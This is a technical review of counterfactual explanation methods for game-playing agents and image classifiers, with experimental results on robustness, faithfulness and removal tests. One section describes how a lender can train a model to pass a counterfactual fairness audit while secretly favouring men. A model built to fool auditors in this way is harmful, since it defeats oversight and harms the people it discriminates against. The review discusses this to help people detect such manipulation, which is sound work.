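STACHE, the method of Elashkin and Grumberg, changes named facts, such as the taxi's position, whether or not the agent could make the change. It can therefore move the passenger to another landmark in a single step, which RACCER cannot do.

STACHE also reports how stable a decision is. The robustness region of a state contains every state one can get to by changing one fact at a time without ever changing the policy's action. To map it, the method checks all states one change away from the query state, then continues outward from those where the action stayed the same. It stops at states where the action changes, and these include the nearest counterfactuals. For larger problems, a shorter version of the search stops at the distance where the action first changes.

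For the well-trained taxi's decision to pick up its passenger, the region contains just three states, which differ only in the destination. There are four possible destinations, and the missing one is presumably the square where the passenger is already waiting. The policy's response there is weak evidence about its ordinary decisions, because the game ends once a passenger reaches the destination. The same rule makes 96 of the game's 500 states unreachable, namely those in which the passenger is waiting at the destination while the taxi is somewhere else. STACHE includes these states in its search, so a user may see a "nearest" counterfactual in which the policy had no reason to learn a sensible action.

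Region sizes are hard to interpret without knowing the task. In another state, the taxi has to drive south towards its passenger. A half-trained policy drove north, and its region contained only the query state. The fully trained policy drove south, and its region contained 125 states. A large region was therefore a sign of competence for driving, even though a competent pick-up had a very small region.

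Elashkin and Grumberg also tested an agent that walks to a goal in an empty room. In one state, where the agent moves forward, the region had only two states, and shifting the agent by one square made it turn instead. They interpret this as a brittle decision. But an empty room often has several equally short routes to the goal, and a policy can switch between them without taking a longer path. As in Korkmaz's numerical example, a small change can flip an action because two actions are almost equally good.

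### Running a learned model backwards

RACCER needs an environment that it can run repeatedly from any state. Singh and colleagues replace the environment with a reverse world model, a network that predicts an earlier state from the result of the action a user expected. It learns from the same recordings of the agent's play as the ordinary world model, but in reverse order and without the rewards. Because both models learn from the agent's experience, the generated state should resemble situations the agent has encountered.

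If one of Singh and colleagues' coffee-making agents fails because an ingredient is missing, the ideal explanation is a picture of the kitchen with the ingredient back in its usual place. No sequence of the agent's actions could produce that state in the altered kitchen, so a rule that allowed only reachable states would exclude this explanation. But a person can put the ingredient back, and they want their explanations to help users make such changes to the agent's surroundings.

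The method is limited by what its models have learned. Singh and colleagues warn that world models tend to forget how parts of the environment work if those parts do not matter to the policy. The generated states may therefore be poor when the correct explanation is far from what the agent usually does.

### Editing the simulator to test a claim

Researchers can also edit a game's internal state directly, as Witty et al. and Blüml et al. did to test how well agents cope with change. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) used such edits to test other people's explanations. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that relied on saliency maps. Forty of the claims included an account of what the agent had learned, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

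A saliency method typically blurs or masks some pixels and measures how the network's output changes. This creates images that the game would never draw, and it may not correspond to any change in the game itself. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a version of several Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object, and let the game draw the frame. They distinguish three kinds of edit:

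- A distortion changes pixels but nothing in the game, as adversarial noise does.
- A semantics-preserving edit changes the game but keeps the relationship under study, as when the whole board is mirrored.
- A "fat-hand" edit unintentionally changes something else that matters, as moving the player to a new position might.

Atrey and colleagues first tested an agent trained on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the bricks, and a popular claim is that they learn to aim at it. The agent's saliency map did highlight the area around the tunnel. If the agent was aiming there, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, but it faded when they shifted them left and grew stronger when they shifted them right. The paddle's position on the right might have explained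 this, so they also moved the paddle and ball to the left, but the original pattern still did not return. The highlight evidently depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, so the map is not good evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. The agent might still do so, because the test measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

The second test used Amidar, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, possibly because the agent uses the score to track where it is on its usual route. Atrey and colleagues held the score fixed, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These edits reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died earlier, but the score's saliency stayed almost the same. Changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27). The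 saliency map showed that the score had some influence on the agent, but not how changing the score would affect its play.

In the third test, enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, which would suggest that the agent watches for nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the saliency of one of the five enemies correlated modestly with its distance from the player (−0.28). When Atrey and colleagues changed that enemy's distance themselves, the correlation almost disappeared (−0.03), and it was close to zero for the other four. They concluded that saliency maps can suggest explanations but cannot confirm them.

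### What ordinary play cannot separate

The Amidar score also shows why reachable states may not be enough to identify what an agent bases its decisions on. In ordinary play, the score rises as the agent covers more of the board. A reachable state with a different score will therefore usually show a different position too, and it would be unclear which one changed the agent's action. Atrey and colleagues could separate them only by displaying scores that did not fit the board. Even then, the lost reward does not prove that the agent normally relies on the score, since the mismatch may have disrupted its network.

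The bike-sharing scheme has the same problem on a larger scale. If the policy moves five bikes, the stock changes at two stations, and customers keep renting and returning bikes in the meantime. Even the tree search, which changed the fewest features, returned states that differed from the query state in about 12 of the 38 features. An operator who sees all 12 cannot tell which of them mattered. Someone could restore the features one at a time and rerun the policy after each change, but many of the intermediate states would be impossible in the real scheme.

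Gajcin argues that counterfactuals for agents should not be required to have features similar to the original state's, because two similar states can be many moves apart. This is reasonable if the user wants to know how to get the agent to act differently. If the user wants to know why it acted as it did, even an unreachable state that differs in one feature is more useful than a reachable one that differs in 12.

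The need for a simulator limits these methods further. To use RACCER on the bike-sharing task, Gajcin and colleagues had to add a function that returns the simulation to any earlier state. A live bike-sharing scheme or a car on a real road can't be reset this way. *ACTER*, which also searches over past actions, suggests building a model of the environment from recorded data in such cases. But the model may be wrong about which states the agent could reach.

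Finally, a search that starts from ordinary play cannot find faults that appear only outside it. In Blüml and colleagues' tests, some agents that could cross a busy road in Freeway failed once all the cars stopped. Nothing the agent does can stop the cars, so RACCER would never show this state. Its fidelity cost narrows the search further, to situations the agent tends to reach. This helps a user who wants to know what the agent will do in ordinary play, but a developer looking for hidden faults also has to test states the agent would never reach by itself.

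## Can a realistic state still exploit a weakness of the model?

Suppose a quirk in a Pac-Man agent's network makes it turn right when the nearest ghost is exactly seven squares away, but left when the ghost is five, six, eight or nine squares away. In the query state the ghost is six squares away. A search over reachable states finds that the agent would have turned right if the ghost had been one square further away. This state is realistic and the explanation is true, but a viewer will probably conclude that the agent turns right once ghosts are far enough away, which is false.

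Limiting the search to realistic images or reachable states excludes faint noise, but the network can still respond inconsistently to those that remain.

### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found such weaknesses in image classifiers. Nobody knows the exact data manifold of ordinary photographs, so they created a dataset whose manifold they knew. A program generates the images by shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. An image is on the manifold if some setting of the program produces it.

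They first ran an ordinary attack that could change any pixel. The attacked images left the manifold almost at a right angle, since the nearest realistic image was nearly always the original. They then ran a second attack that could not leave the manifold. Like the "natural" attack NAE, it alters an image's short code z instead of its pixels, and looks for a small change ζ that solves

maximise L(f(decoder(z + ζ)), y) subject to no entry of ζ exceeding 0.3 in size

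Here f is the classifier, y is the true label, and L is a loss that rises as the classifier's output moves away from y. Each class had its own encoder and decoder, so that an altered 5 would still be a 5. Otherwise, the attack could have turned the 5 into a 6, and the classifier's new output would have been correct.

The second, on-manifold attack also succeeded, though Stutz and colleagues found such images much harder to obtain. On handwritten characters and pictures of clothing, where a learned generator approximated the true manifold, the changes included removing the tail of an 8 and the collar of a pullover. They argue that these are generalisation errors, the mistakes any classifier makes on new images. When they increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell along with the ordinary error rate, while that of the unrestricted attack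 hardly changed.

By the same reasoning, an agent with more varied experience should respond erratically to fewer realistic states, but most agents will still respond erratically to some. A search for the nearest state in which the agent acts differently is likely to find these.

### The non-adversarial rate

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, turned this concern into a test. They train a second network to imitate the classifier's outputs, which is known as distillation, and start it from different random weights. Then they check whether each counterfactual also changes the output of the copy:

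non-adversarial rate = N_both / N_flipped

N_flipped is the number of counterfactuals that flip the original classifier, and N_both is the number that also flip the copy. A flip that depends on the original's exact weights should not occur in the copy.

They compared four methods, all of which use a diffusion model to keep images realistic. DiME repeatedly estimates the finished image and uses the classifier's response to that estimate to steer the generation. FastDiME is a quicker version. ACE filters the classifier's gradients through the diffusion model. Their own method, SCE, does the same with gradients from a smoothed copy of the classifier. In the table, the first number is the percentage of images for which the method flipped the classifier's prediction, and the second is the non-adversarial rate.

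| Task | DiME | FastDiME | ACE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: smiling | 100 / 91.0 | 100 / 78.0 | 99 / 98.0 | 81 / 92.6 |
| Faces: blond hair | 92 / 64.1 | 75 / 52.3 | 51 / 80.4 | 91 / 97.8 |
| Faces with a planted tag (ResNet-18) | 88.5 / 12.4 | 57.5 / 14.8 | 34 / 55.9 | 94 / 100 |
| Faces with a planted tag (vision transformer) | 90 / 15.6 | 75 / 10.7 | 59 / 54.6 | 66.5 / 63.9 |
| Synthetic squares | 31.9 / 28.4 | 24 / 36.7 | 3.4 / 100 | 100 / 96.1 |
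| Tissue samples | 93 / 44.6 | 77.5 / 60.0 | 56.5 / 29.2 | 53 / 100 |

The planted tag is a copyright mark in the corner of the photograph. It tends to appear with one of the two labels, so the classifier can use it as a shortcut for recognising smiles. With ResNet-18, DiME flipped the classifier's prediction for 88.5 per cent of these faces, but only 12.4 per cent of those flips carried over to the copy. About 11 of every 100 attempts therefore passed both checks, even though a diffusion model had shaped every image.

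The comparison favours SCE, because SCE searches with one distilled copy and the test uses another. Bender and colleagues also used a measure that avoids this problem. They simulated a user who knows which features are legitimate, uses the counterfactuals to correct the training data, and retrains the classifier. With the tag and the ResNet-18 network, using SCE's images removed 69.6 per cent of the classifier's errors, compared with 37.8 per cent for ACE, 8.3 for FastDiME and 3.0 for DiME. The methods with the highest non-adversarial rates were also the most useful for repairing the classifier.

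The rate is misleading without the number of flips. ACE scored 100 per cent on the synthetic squares but flipped only 3.4 per cent of the images, so it rarely gave an explanation. On ordinary smiling faces, ACE produced an image that passed both checks in 97 of 100 attempts, while SCE did so in only 75.

The results on the images of squares also show how much realism contributes. Each image contains a square on a plain background, and the classifier is supposed to judge the square's brightness. In the training data, the background's brightness mostly matches the label too, and the classifier learned to rely on it. Removing the diffusion model from SCE lowered its non-adversarial rate from 96.1 to 41.4 per cent. Realism therefore eliminates many exploits, although the results for DiME and FastDiME show that many can remain. With the diffusion model but no smoothing, SCE could flip only 2 per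 cent of the images, too few to show how smoothing affects the rate.

Even a counterfactual that flips both networks' decisions can highlight the wrong feature. Bender and colleagues also measured how often the counterfactuals changed the feature that dominates the classifier's decisions, relative to how often that feature dominates. Without the step that limits SCE's edits to a few regions, its non-adversarial rate on the squares was still 93.6 per cent, but it scored only 25.8 per cent on this measure. Most of its images changed something that affected both networks but was not the main thing either used.

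A follow-up, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), no longer uses gradients to search, because they often lead to adversarial noise. The new method edits an image by changing one component at a time, such as the presence of rail tracks, taken from a dictionary of components in a vision model's internal representation. It accepts an edit only if the finished picture changes the real classifier's decision and the intended component has measurably changed. Such an edit cannot change the decision by combining thousands of unrelated pixel changes.

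The method showed that a classifier that distinguishes railway freight cars from passenger cars relied on a central view down a receding track. Retraining the classifier to reduce this reliance raised average accuracy from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent. People still had to look at the pictures, because the automatically generated component names were unreliable. For example, editing the component named "bin" changed the body of the railway car.

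### Applying the test to a policy

All of these experiments used image classifiers. To run the test on an agent, a researcher could record what the agent observes and the probabilities it gives to its actions, then train a second network from a different random start to reproduce them. The recordings should include some random actions, as Huber and colleagues' did, because the copy must respond to situations the agent seldom enters. The researcher would then check the copy on new recordings and confirm that it agrees with the agent in the query state. The non-adversarial rate would be the share of valid counterfactual states in which the copy also chooses the target action.

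A low rate might not mean that the counterfactuals exploit a weakness of the model. If two actions are almost equally good, a tiny error in the imitation can change which one the copy chooses. It would help to record how much each network's probability for the target action rises, as well as whether the action changes. The copy may also miss a rule that the agent follows. For example, if the agent changes direction whenever the score passes 1,000 but the recordings contain few such scores, the copy may never learn the rule, and a counterfactual that correctly reveals it would fail the test.

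A high rate is not conclusive either. Huang and colleagues found that changes computed on one agent often harmed other agents trained on the same game, so an exploit can work on agents with different weights. If the recordings contain enough frames with a ghost seven squares away, the copy will also learn to turn right in them, and the misleading counterfactual will pass. Finding this quirk would take a separate test with the ghost at other distances.

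### When the generator supplies the reasons

A powerful image generator creates the opposite problem. Its picture may be convincing because of what the generator has learned about the world, regardless of what the model being explained has learned. *Back to the Feature* (2025) describes one method that puts the name of the target class into the prompt of a text-to-image model. If someone used it on the freight car classifier, with "freight car" in the prompt, the generator might draw a perfect freight car on a receding track. The classifier would change its output because of the track, but the viewer would attribute the change to the car.

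The non-adversarial rate can't detect this, because a typical picture of a freight car on a track would also flip the copy's output. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes more generally that it is hard to tell whether a generated image reflects the classifier's decision boundary or the generator's learned model of a normal image, or is a by-product of the search.

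*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem by using three methods to change an image of a handwritten 9 so that a simple classifier would call it a 7. Wachter and colleagues' method returned an image almost identical to the original, and a second method returned what looked like an adversarial example. The third, REVISE, searches the codes of a separate generative network and produced a much more believable 7. The classifier was highly confident that all three images were 7s. The believable 7 is not necessarily the best explanation, because it depends partly on what the generative network has learned about 7s.

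Altmeyer and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness separately from plausibility. A counterfactual is faithful, in their sense, if it resembles what the model itself has learned to associate with the target class. To find out what that is, they start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them towards a higher score for the class, adding a little noise at each step. If x̂₁ to x̂ₙ are the resulting samples, then

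unfaithfulness(x′) = average distance from x′ to x̂₁, …, x̂ₙ

Implausibility is the same average with real examples in place of the samples.

Their method, ECCCo, uses no separate generator. It minimises

L(x′, y′) + λ₁ d(x, x′) + λ₂ E(x′, y′) + λ₃ Ω(x′)

The first two terms are the familiar ones for reaching the target output y′ and staying close to the original. The energy, E, falls as the model's raw score for the target class rises, and Ω penalises inputs that leave the model uncertain. The table gives results for California housing data, and lower numbers are better. One group of networks had ordinary training, and the other was also trained to generate realistic inputs.

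| Method | Ordinary: unfaithfulness | Ordinary: implausibility | Generative: unfaithfulness | Generative: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

REVISE produced equally plausible counterfactuals for the ordinary and generative networks, although the ordinary networks had learned much less about what realistic inputs look like. ECCCo's counterfactuals were over three times as implausible as REVISE's for the ordinary networks, but nearly as plausible as REVISE's for the generative ones. A user who saw only the REVISE results could not tell that the two groups differ.

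ECCCo has an advantage on this measure of faithfulness, because its energy term pushes x′ towards inputs that the measure scores highly. The measure also separated the methods poorly on handwritten digits, where the scores for the simplest network ranged only from 0.243 to 0.248. And it shows what the model associates with a class, which is slightly different from what the user wants to know, namely which change made the output flip.

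Adapting the measure to agents would need care, because many agents estimate the future reward of each action, and the estimate for "left" can be high simply because every action would do well in that state. Sampling states with a high estimate for "left" would then show which states the agent rates highly. It would be better to sample states in which "left" scores well above the alternatives.

A more powerful generator can even make such measurements less informative. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains time-series models, warns that it can raise measured faithfulness while blurring the contrast the measure depends on. The paper therefore tests its generator directly by checking how often real observations fall within the predicted ranges. The ranges were unreliable on exactly the kinds of data where the explanations had scored as most faithful.

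### Models built to mislead a search

The weaknesses described so far arose by accident in training, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) created some on purpose in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*. They imagined a lender who wants to favour men but has to pass an audit. The auditor searches for the smallest change that would get each rejected applicant a loan, and checks that men and women need changes of similar size. The lender trains a model to pass this check, together with a small secret adjustment δ that gives men a much easier route to approval. In one example, δ included changing a man's age by half a year.

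The trick exploits the fact that gradient-based searches can get stuck, so their result depends on where they start. The model is trained so that a search from the applicant's real data stops far from that data, while a search from the data plus δ stops close to it. The auditor sees a valid counterfactual, but a much closer one exists.

Slack and colleagues tested this on real data with four search methods. One dataset was used to predict violent crime in American communities, with "low risk" as the favourable output. With Wachter and colleagues' search, the average distance to that output was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others, so the model looked fair. When the researchers added δ to the data of the other communities, their average distance fell to 1.8. The model was 80.9 per cent accurate, compared with 81.2 per cent for an unmanipulated one. On German credit data,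 adding δ roughly halved the distance.

A realism check would not have helped much. The misleading counterfactuals were only slightly less realistic than those of an unmanipulated model, and those found with δ were more realistic. Adding random noise to the input before starting the search worked better and reduced δ's advantage to a factor of 1.2, although the model in that test was only 75 per cent accurate. Using fewer features or a smaller network also made the manipulation harder.

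These experiments involved no agents, but any search that follows a policy's gradients could stop too early in the same way. Elashkin and Grumberg's exhaustive search of small worlds cannot miss a closer counterfactual. The manipulation also works only if the model's owner knows roughly how the auditor will search, which is likely if the audit procedure is public.

### Retraining the model

If the weakness is in the model, a developer can try to remove it by retraining. The new counterfactuals then describe the new model, so they don't help explain why the old one caused an accident. Retraining is an option for systems still in development.

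The standard technique is adversarial training, which looks for the most damaging small change to each training example and teaches the model to withstand it:

minimise over w the sum over examples of max L(f(x + δ; w), y), with no entry of δ larger than ε

where w stands for the model's weights. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, warn that robust models, for all their more meaningful counterfactuals, are often much less accurate. Stutz and colleagues dispute that the loss of accuracy is inevitable. On their dataset of letters, adversarial training matched the accuracy of ordinary training when it had 1.5 to 2 times as many examples.

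Counterfactual training, the method by Altmeyer and colleagues mentioned earlier, adds a second component. At each stage it generates counterfactuals for the current model and compares them with real examples x⁺ of the target class, using the energy E from above:

E(x⁺, y′) − E(x′, y′)

Training reduces this difference, raising the model's score for real examples and lowering it for counterfactuals. An implausible counterfactual that scored highly at one stage will therefore score lower at the next.

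The reduction in implausibility of up to 90 per cent came from an artificial dataset of two concentric circles, and the reductions on real data were smaller. The table shows how much implausibility fell on two measures, one based on average distance and one that compares whole distributions, and how validity changed.

| Data | Reduction, average distance | Reduction, distributions | Validity, ordinary → counterfactual training |
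|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 11% | 63% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card defaults | 10% | 50% | 100% → 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% | 100% → 94% |
| Adult (income) | No clear change | 34% | 99% → 68% |
| Handwritten digits | 6% | No clear change | 100% → 100% |

Altmeyer and colleagues expected validity to fall, because the training removes easy, implausible ways to reach the target. They suggest that longer searches would recover some of the loss. Robustness improved greatly, since some ordinary models dropped to almost zero accuracy under attack. Accuracy on unaltered data fell substantially only for the Give Me Some Credit dataset.

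The method is designed for classification, where the data contain real examples of each class. An agent has no such examples, since actions have no true labels. A developer could use states in which the current policy chooses the target action, but these states would change as the policy learns, and early in training the policy would often choose poorly.

### What robust training does to an agent's values

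Adversarial training can also distort the values an agent assigns to actions it doesn't take, a risk Korkmaz describes. The training penalises any action that a small change to the state could make the highest-ranked. The second-best action is usually the closest to the top, so lowering its value reduces the penalty most. The agent can then rank it below actions that are actually worse.

Korkmaz checked this on three Atari games by forcing the agents, in a randomly chosen fraction of the steps, to take the action they ranked second or, in a separate run, the action they ranked last. The table gives the average loss over all fractions, from none of the steps to all of them, where 0 means no loss and 1 means the lowest possible score.

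| Game | Ordinary agent: second-ranked | Ordinary agent: last-ranked | Robust agent: second-ranked | Robust agent: last-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Road Runner | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Freeway | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

An agent with accurate values should lose more from taking its last-ranked action than its second-ranked one. The ordinary agents did, though only barely in Freeway. The robust agents lost more from the second-ranked action in all three games, so they had ranked their alternatives in the wrong order. They also overestimated the value of their preferred action, though they scored about as well as the ordinary agents.

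Such errors would carry over to counterfactual states. If training has pushed the value of "right" too low, the search has to change the state more before the agent turns right. A Pac-Man agent might then appear to turn only when a ghost is in the next square, when a good policy would turn much sooner. The counterfactual would describe the retrained agent correctly, but it would reflect a distortion that the retraining introduced.

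Korkmaz measured game scores and did not generate counterfactual states, so it is unclear how often this would happen or whether more readable images would make up for it. A developer could repeat the experiment on a retrained agent before relying on its counterfactuals, since the experiment requires only the agent's ranking of its actions and a game to try them in.

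## Which tests separate real decision factors from exploited weaknesses?

A counterfactual can pass all the checks described so far and still mislead. The policy may really choose the target action, the state may be reachable, and a copy of the network may switch to that action too, which is what the non-adversarial rate measures. But these checks don't show that the ghost is a decision factor, meaning that it has a consistent effect across situations. Finding that out requires testing many states, or trying the explanation method on an agent whose reasons the tester already controls.

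### Agents with a known cause

Researchers planted causes of behaviour in some of the agents from earlier sections. Olson and colleagues hid the laser cannon from one agent, and Huber and colleagues varied the rewards of three others. Tests on these agents measure whether an explanation method recovers the planted cause, so they catch methods that produce sensible pictures of the game regardless of the agent. For example, a method fails if its counterfactual suggests that the agent that couldn't see its cannon would have moved right had the cannon been elsewhere.

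Hiding an object shows more reliably what an agent's decisions depend on than changing its reward does. Hidden pixels cannot influence the network, although the agent might still infer where its cannon is from the shots it fires. Rewarding an agent for eating power pills only makes it likely that the pills influence its decisions. The agent may instead learn a fixed route that happens to pass them, and follow the same route when a pill is missing.

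A method can also pass by accident if it rarely alters the cannon for any agent, because it will then probably leave the blinded agent's cannon unchanged too. The test therefore needs a second agent that can see its cannon, and the method should sometimes move the cannon for that agent. Even a method that passes may not work on ordinary agents, whose reasons are often subtler than a planted one.

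### Repeating an edit, with a control

For an ordinary agent, a tester can make the same edit in N different states and count the changes of action:

flip rate = (number of states where π(edited s) ≠ π(s)) / N

A robustness region covers the surroundings of one state, whereas the flip rate covers one edit in many states. The flip rate exposes accidental quirks, such as that of the imagined Pac-Man agent that turns right only when a ghost is exactly seven squares away. If the tester starts the ghost at many different distances and moves it one square further away each time, few of these edits will make the agent turn right. Researchers test agents built on language models in a similar way, by editing their prompts.

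The claim being tested has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects matter, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result. By contrast, they cite a published claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, which no obvious experiment could refute. They also warn that repeated edits work poorly on agents with memory.

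A high flip rate can still mislead if the agent is reacting to the strangeness of the edited screen. A control edit helps detect this. The tester changes something irrelevant by the same amount and checks whether the action changes as often.

A control that matches only the number of altered pixels can be much milder than the edit under test, so it is better to match the shape of the altered area as well. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blanked out half of every photograph in a dataset of birds and trained new classifiers on the results. The classifiers were right 71 per cent of the time when the missing half consisted of scattered pixels, but 28 per cent of the time when it was a single rectangle.

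### A worked test

Suppose a counterfactual picture suggests that a ghost made Pac-Man turn left at a junction. The numbers in this example are invented. A tester collects 100 states in which the agent turns left while a ghost is in the right-hand corridor, and edits each state in three separate ways:

- Remove the ghost from the corridor.
- Remove a ghost of the same size from the far side of the maze.
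- Leave both ghosts and add random noise, with the same total squared change as erasing the nearby ghost.

The table shows how often the action changes for four imaginary agents. The number in brackets is how often it changes to "right", the action the explanation predicts.

| Agent | Nearby ghost removed | Distant ghost removed | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 (76) | 6 (2) | 4 (1) |
| B | 80 (70) | 74 (66) | 5 (1) |
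| C | 81 (22) | 77 (19) | 79 (20) |
| D | 9 (3) | 6 (2) | 4 (1) |

Only agent A's results support the claim. Removing the nearby ghost changes agent A's action far more often than either control does, and the agent then nearly always turns right. Agent B responds almost as strongly to the removal of a distant ghost as to the removal of a nearby one. It may never have encountered a maze with a ghost missing, and in that case the picture would give the wrong reason for its turn.

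Agent C changes its action whatever the tester does, and its changes are split about evenly among its four other actions, as they would be by chance. Agent D hardly responds to the ghost at all. Suppose two of its states flip under both removals. That leaves seven that flip only when the nearby ghost is removed and four that flip only when the distant one is. If the two removals were equally effective, a split at least this uneven would occur about 55 per cent of the time. The original picture could still be valid, since it might show one of the nine states that flipped when the nearby ghost was removed.

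Agent D might still avoid ghosts if most of the 100 states have two of them in the corridor, because removing one would leave the way blocked. The tester would have to remove both. Agent A kept its action in 18 states, perhaps because there was a pill on the left. For those states, "the ghost made it turn" is the wrong answer, even though ghosts are a decision factor in general. The tester should also add a ghost to states where the corridor is empty and the agent turns right. If agent A then turns left, the ghost's presence is enough to cause the turn in those states.

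Random noise is a weak control, because an attacker who can compute which direction to change the input needs a far smaller change. Agent A's four flips show that the size of the change does not explain the result, but they do not show that the agent is hard to attack. If a generative network erases the ghost, it may also leave traces that influence the policy. To check for this, the tester should also have the network redraw an empty stretch of corridor, much as Yang and colleagues pasted filled-in patches onto empty road.

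### Removal tests and unfamiliar inputs

Removal tests are the usual way to score explanations of agents. According to Cheng and colleagues, researchers remove the features or moments that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. Removing other features or moments should make little difference. The test catches explanations that point to things the agent ignores, but performance may also fall because the remaining input is unlike anything the agent has seen.

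*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. Its image classifier was right 76.7 per cent of the time on ordinary photographs, but only 0.5 per cent of the time after a random 90 per cent of the pixels were replaced with an average colour. A new classifier trained on such images reached 63.5 per cent, so the images still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects.

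They therefore proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest from both the training and the test images, trains new networks from scratch, and measures how much accuracy they lose. They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. When they removed the 12 useless features first, the original model's accuracy soon fell, which made a completely wrong ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12 and started on the useful ones. On real photographs, many popular methods ranked pixels no better than chance.

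A serious drawback of retraining is that it tests a different agent from the one being explained. For example, the Pong agent follows its opponent's paddle. If a researcher hides the paddle and trains a new agent, the new agent can learn to follow the ball and may play just as well. ROAR results would then suggest that the paddle is unimportant, although the original agent depends on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they test a different model and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of a piece of information is removed.

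ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. Song and colleagues blurred the importance maps before using them, which improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Removing pixels according to a blurred map tends to take out solid patches, which does more damage than removing scattered pixels.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, see the problem with unfamiliar inputs differently. They argue that, for one particular trained model, removing the features certainly caused the drop. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and its response to unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on other things, such as its random starting parameters. Suppose a model learns to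 label single words as positive or negative. Removing the only word leaves a blank placeholder that never appeared in training, so the score compares the model's output for the word with an output that the training data did not determine.

They studied two scores for text, where f is the model's confidence in its original output and R is the set of words that an explanation selects:

sufficiency = f(all words) − f(only R)

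comprehensiveness = f(all words) − f(all words except R)

A good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. To make shortened texts familiar to the models, Hase and colleagues trained them on ordinary texts and on copies with 50 to 95 per cent of the words removed. (They call this counterfactual training, but it is unrelated to Altmeyer and colleagues' method of the same name.) Training on both lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

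The extra training also made good scores harder to obtain. On one dataset of sentence pairs, a random search found small sets of words that made an ordinary model 1.5 points more confident than the full text did. For models with the extra training, the best sets it found lowered confidence by 15.4 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. So a search for explanations that score well on a removal test can exploit the same weaknesses as a search for counterfactuals.

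A developer could use this remedy on an agent by deleting random objects during training, but the explanations would then apply only to the retrained agent.

### Predicting what the agent will do

Another test is simulatability, or how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. A counterfactual that flips a single decision by accident is less likely to pass, because the explanation has to help predict behaviour in states other than the one it describes.

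Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a benchmark of this kind, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench. Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The researchers trained three policies with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one receives a penalty for attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a state and a question such as "Why does the model collect wood?" or "When will the model sleep?"

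A language model then reads each explanation and derives five predictions from it. Each prediction specifies a change to the state and the action that should follow. The benchmark makes each change, runs the policy and counts how often the policy takes the predicted action.

Kim and colleagues used the benchmark to test FAX, a system that checks an explanation before showing it to the user. A language model drafts an answer using several explanation tools and splits the draft into separate claims. FAX then runs up to three tests on the policy for each doubtful claim. If the draft attributes a decision to iron, for example, FAX can remove the iron and see whether the action changes. The final answer should drop or rewrite refuted claims and express uncertainty about unsettled ones. The table compares FAX with simpler approaches, using scores from 0 to 1.

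| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model free to use tools | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Language model following fixed steps, no checks | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Same steps, then general reflection on the draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
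| Same steps, then tests on the policy (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Unchecked language models wrote fluent explanations that seemed informative, but at least four in five of the predictions drawn from them were wrong. Asking the model to reflect on its draft and revise it didn't help. In a separate comparison that started from identical drafts, the drafts revised this way scored 0.18, the same as the unrevised ones, while FAX scored 0.40. The improvement therefore came from testing the claims, not from rewriting the text.

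The score of 0.46 does not mean that 46 per cent of FAX's statements are true. Each explanation determines its own tests, so one that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of test states for all explanations.

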